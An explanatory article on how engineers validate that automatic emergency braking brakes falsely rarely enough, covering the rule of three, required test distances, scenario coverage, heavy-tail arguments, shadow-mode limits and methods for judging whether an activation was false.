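False braking is hazardous mainly because the car behind may not stop in time. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) turns the standard's AEB example into a complete test. In the example, AEB must not brake falsely more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, on the reasoning that a system meant to prevent such collisions should not create more opportunities for them than it could remove. Continental, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, funded the work.

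To find the limit on false activations, engineers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. At the American rate of about 5.5 such collisions a year per thousand vehicles, and 18,000 km a year per vehicle, there is one collision every 3.3 million km. The manufacturer can tighten the limit with a safety factor. A factor of three, for example, allows one false activation in about 10 million km.

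This limit counts every false activation as a collision, which makes it strict. It also assumes that AEB prevents all rear-end collisions, which makes it lenient, since the best-known estimates put the share at about half. Betschinske and colleagues suggest a further factor to correct for that.

### Thirty million kilometres without a false activation

A system that brakes falsely once in 10 million km on average can easily drive 10 million km without doing so. If false activations occur independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none is:

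chance of none = e^(−distance driven ÷ average distance between false activations)

If a system is exactly at the limit of one false activation per 10 million km, the chance that it drives 10 million km without one is e^(−1), or 37%. Over 30 million km, the chance falls to e^(−3), or 5%, and it is lower still for a system worse than the limit. Engineers who see no false activations in 30 million km can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one per 10 million km. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the test distance is three times the distance in the limit.

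The distance required depends heavily on the confidence level. The example in ISO 21448 uses 67%, which would require 11 million km, while 99% would require 46 million. The standard does not set a minimum confidence level. Li Auto's shadow run covered 10 million km. Even if it had produced no false activations, it would have shown with 95% confidence only that the rate was below one in 3.3 million km.

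A system that brakes falsely once per 30 million km on average, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37% chance of passing this test. After a failure, the engineers may have to change the system and restart the test from zero. Planning from the start to allow one false activation lengthens the test to 47 million km. If the engineers instead plan for 30 million km and extend the test to 47 million only after a false activation, a system at the limit passes almost 8% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets a second chance.

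Before a car goes on sale, a hundred test cars that each cover 500 km a day would need 600 days to drive 30 million km. After the launch, a fleet as large as the one in NHTSA's Tesla inquiry would cover the same distance in about a day.

The formula also assumes each kilometre is an independent sample. Test cars that repeat the same 3,000 km of road pass the same signs and bridges thousands of times, so engineers learn little from them about other roads. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require engineers to justify their choice of routes as well as the distance.

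To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 5% of emergencies, engineers need about 60 emergencies in a row without a miss. At the illustrative rate of one emergency in 500,000 km, that again takes 30 million km of driving. They also need a reliable way to find emergencies in which the system did not activate.

### The chance of a crash after false braking

Most false activations do not end in a crash, and a manufacturer can take this into account. The standard's formula is:

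tolerable rate of false braking = tolerable rate of harm ÷ (exposure × uncontrollability × severity)

Exposure is the share of false activations in which someone is at risk, for example because a car is close behind. Uncontrollability is the share of those cases in which nobody avoids the crash. Severity is the share of crashes bad enough to count.

If a car is close behind in 20% of false activations and its driver cannot avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, 2% of false activations cause a collision. If the limit is one collision in 10 million km and every collision counts toward it, the system may brake falsely once in 200,000 km, and the test distance falls from 30 million km to 600,000 km.

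This saving depends on the 2%. If the true share is 6%, the test needs 1.8 million km. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulates a remotely driven car that brakes suddenly when it loses its connection, and finds that the probability of a rear-end collision is too high to neglect. Engineers cannot apply that probability directly to AEB, because it depends on how long and how hard the car brakes and how closely other drivers follow.

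Putze and colleagues criticise the standard's example for treating these shares as known from field data and the same for every system. An AEB that mistakes stopping traffic for a threat will brake falsely mostly in dense traffic, where a car is usually close behind, so an average over all driving would understate the danger. They also object that the formula covers only one way false braking can cause harm. On a bus, a standing passenger can fall even if the road behind is empty, and engineers have to add that risk.

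Even a correct calculation covers only physical harm. If a system activates falsely once every 200,000 km and encounters a real emergency once every 500,000 km, it could meet the safety limit even though most of its activations are false.

### Shortcuts and software updates

Engineers can also count false collision predictions, which are more common than false activations because an AEB system brakes for only a few of them. Suppose the system makes one false prediction every 1,000 km and brakes for one in 10,000 of these, which gives one false activation in 10 million km. To show that the share is no higher than one in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 false predictions without an activation. Collecting them takes 30 million km, as much driving as counting false activations directly. This method saves driving only if the predictions come from another source, such as recordings made by older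 cars. Engineers then have to show that those recordings produce the same mix of errors as new driving would.

Another method measures how close the system came to braking falsely and uses these near misses to estimate how often it will brake falsely. Researchers applied the same approach to ordinary driving data to estimate collision rates. Their estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than the rule of three would, but they changed with the measure of closeness chosen. The method is also doubtful for ghost objects, since a false track that appears suddenly may have no near misses before it.

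Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten such approaches and concluded that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Carnegie Mellon University engineer Koopman (2025) warns that every software update potentially invalidates previous driving experience, as do changes in the roads and traffic around the car. He was writing about driverless cars, but the problem is the same for AEB.

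Replaying recordings through the new software is common in the industry and avoids much of the repeated driving. If the cars stored only object tracks, replay can test a new decision stage but not a new detector, which needs the original camera images or radar data. Changing the camera or its position requires new recordings. Recordings also lose their value as a test once engineers have used them to tune a threshold or train a network.

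### Why a list of scenarios stays incomplete

Instead of driving millions of kilometres, engineers could list dangerous situations and test each one in simulation. Suppose they describe a situation by ten features, such as the weather, the light and the object's speed, and give each feature five values. That makes 9.8 million combinations, which at 15 seconds each amount to 4.6 years of simulated driving. A few hundred computers can finish that in days. With twenty features, there are 95 trillion combinations, which amount to 45 million years of simulated driving.

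Engineers can test a sample of situations and assume that the system behaves similarly between them. Betschinske and colleagues cite research showing that this assumption doesn't always hold. For example, the commercial junction system cuts off at 45 degrees. Tests at 40 and 50 degrees would show that its behavior changes somewhere between those angles, and engineers can find the exact angle in the code. A learned controller can have equally abrupt boundaries, but nobody has written down where they are.

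The list also contains only features that someone thought of. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, although neither people nor yellow clothes are rare. The cause was apparently that its training data included no rain or construction sites. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that industry standards concentrate on reducing the risk from specific, identified hazards and assume a human is supervising. The assumption about supervision matters less for AEB, which does have a driver, but the criticism about identified hazards applies fully.

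A worked example in Koopman (2018, *Software Risk and Autonomy*) shows why finding and fixing problems may not be enough. Two vehicles each have one dangerous surprise per million miles (1.6 million km). Both complete a billion miles of testing, and engineers then fix everything the tests revealed.

| | Few types of surprise | Many types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
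| Each type occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Types seen during the test | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |

Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy tail. Each type of case is so rare that it hardly matters by itself, but there are so many types that together they are common. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that driving and fixing each failure as it occurs might never be enough, alone, to make such a vehicle safe enough.

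The rule of three works for both vehicles because it counts all surprises together, without needing a list of them. When a system fails the test, the tail of rare cases determines how much the next round of fixes will help.

Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and the slides put a question mark after the claim that the real world has a heavy tail. A manufacturer could check whether its own AEB's false activations have a heavy tail by sorting them by cause. If 80 out of 100 have a cause that appears only once, about 80% of the next ones will probably have a new cause.

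### Objections to the heavy-tail argument

*The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* argues for learning on the road. Engineers correct every mistake a car makes, so each mile in public traffic makes the system safer, and driving there may be the only way to find some problems.

The disagreement is largely about how much one correction fixes. In Koopman's second case, each fix removes one type out of 100,000. But one improvement to how a radar measures height may remove false tracks from bridges, signs and gantries together. If each of the 1,000 fixes removed 50 types at random, surprises would become 39% rarer instead of 1%, which is still far less than the first vehicle achieves.

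A reader commenting on *What's hard about long tails* objects that real losses have an upper limit, so very rare events cannot add up to an infinite risk. This is correct, but Koopman's example does not depend on infinite losses. All its surprises are equally bad, and the difficulty comes from how many there are.

Tech Brew (2026) reports that many robotaxi problems, such as trouble around school buses, arise in relatively common situations. Koopman calls anything under-represented in the training data an edge case, however common it is on the road. This definition is useful for deciding what data to collect. But a badly chosen threshold can cause errors even in familiar scenes, so Koopman is wrong to add that any mistake without an equipment fault must involve an edge case.

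Most of this debate concerns driverless cars, which must choose an action in every situation. AEB can leave an unclear situation to the driver, but it will then miss some emergencies.

### Situations missing from the rules and from the data

Engineers can read a time-to-collision (TTC) rule, but they cannot list everything that might produce a track that triggers it. The track could come from a car, a metal bridge joint or a cloud of steam. Reading the rule therefore helps most after a false activation, when engineers can tell whether the track or the threshold was wrong, then calculate how a new threshold would have affected every other recorded event.

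More varied data can improve a learned controller, as it did Li Auto's, but the controller remains weak where that data has gaps. Koopman distinguishes situations far outside the training data, such as a frozen road for a system trained in dry and wet weather, from situations that fall between two familiar groups, such as a damp road. The network will produce an answer in both cases, possibly with high confidence. For a braking network that receives only tracks, an in-between case might be a person on an electric scooter, who moves faster than a pedestrian and turns more sharply than a cyclist.

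Adding training examples does not always fix a failure. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that systems in which one network does most of the driving are harder to correct, but admits this is speculation. A small braking network may be easier to retrain. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that learning from data becomes less efficient for rare scenarios. Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems, only conjectures that the effect is worse in the deep networks that cars use.

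### What shadow mode leaves out

Shadow mode provides the distance cheaply, but because the system does not brake, the recording cannot show whether the driver behind would have stopped or whether the car's own driver would have floored the accelerator in alarm. Real braking also changes the controller's next inputs, because the car's nose dips and the camera's view shifts, which might make a false track disappear or persist.

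A car that saves data only when the controller triggers will also lose some rare cases, because it keeps no record of a pedestrian it never detected. Also saving data when the driver brakes hard or steers sharply would recover some of these cases, but not those in which the driver noticed nothing either.

Real emergencies are hard to confirm too. When the controller would have braked for a stopped car and the driver then brakes hard and avoids it, someone has to judge whether the cars would have collided without the driver's braking.

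### Deciding whether an activation was false

In a test that allows no false activations, one misjudged activation can change the result. Over 30 million km, a car that meets an emergency every 500,000 km should brake correctly about 60 times. A good system fails if reviewers wrongly call one of those activations false, and a bad system may pass if they accept one false activation as justified.

The three reviewers who judged the drone recordings for Betschinske and Peters sometimes disagreed, and also overlooked errors in the data. In 38 events, the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped although no crash had happened. The reviewers were told to flag such errors, but one caught only half, and all three missed the same error. Betschinske and Peters add that a reviewer may accept braking for a ghost object because the scene looks dangerous for some other reason. A recording should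 therefore include which object triggered the brakes.

The automatic test in the same study, called the prediction-divergence method, compares what the AEB predicted with what happened:

1. It takes the path the car actually drove and moves the car along it as if the driver had not reacted, keeping the acceleration from the moment of the prediction.
2. It moves the other road user exactly as recorded.
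3. If the two outlines touch, the prediction was correct and the activation counts as true. Otherwise it counts as false.

The reviewers' first ratings differed from the method's classification by an average of 0.31 points on a five-point scale, slightly less than they differed from one another. But at least one reviewer was neutral or disagreed on 21 of the 36 activations that the method classified as true. In 18 of these, easing off the accelerator a little or braking very gently would have prevented the collision. Many of these would be nuisance activations by the definitions used here. All 15 disputed cases among the false activations were close passes.

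The method is designed to err towards calling activations false. If a driver swerves around a stopped car, it uses the swerving path, finds no collision and counts the braking as false. This prevents a manufacturer from hiding false activations, but it also means that a test allowing no false activations would reject good systems. Betschinske and Peters recommend using the method to check human reviewers' work, but not yet to replace them.

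In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Gong and Wang (2026) used simpler criteria to classify 123 activations on 20 Volvo city buses in London. The system was observed in shadow mode or without intervention between December 2023 and May 2026. They counted an activation as false if the time to collision was above a threshold that rose with speed and was at least 1.4 seconds, or if the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds. By this definition, 63 of the activations (51%) were false.

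| Situation when AEB triggered | Activations | Counted as false |
|---|---|---|
| Object ahead, TTC within the threshold | 14 | 3 |
| Object ahead, TTC above the threshold | 38 | 38 |
| Object ahead, no usable TTC | 11 | 5 |
| No radar object ahead | 60 | 17 |

The driver criterion is the weak part because it classifies an activation as false when a distracted driver fails to brake, which is when AEB is meant to help. It also classified 43 activations with no radar object ahead as true because the driver was braking, perhaps for a bus stop. Some of these may have involved an object that only the camera detected, but the criteria did not cover this.

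By the TTC criterion alone, 42 of the 123 activations (34%) would be false. Keeping both criteria and also counting every activation without a radar object as false would raise that to 106 (86%). Both calculations cover the same buses and software.

Two of the 20 buses produced 53 of the 123 activations, including 38 of the false ones. A badly aligned sensor or an unusual route could explain this, and either would violate the assumption that false activations occur independently at one constant rate. Video would show whether many of the activations were false, but Gong and Wang had it for only one, which was a response to a real threat.
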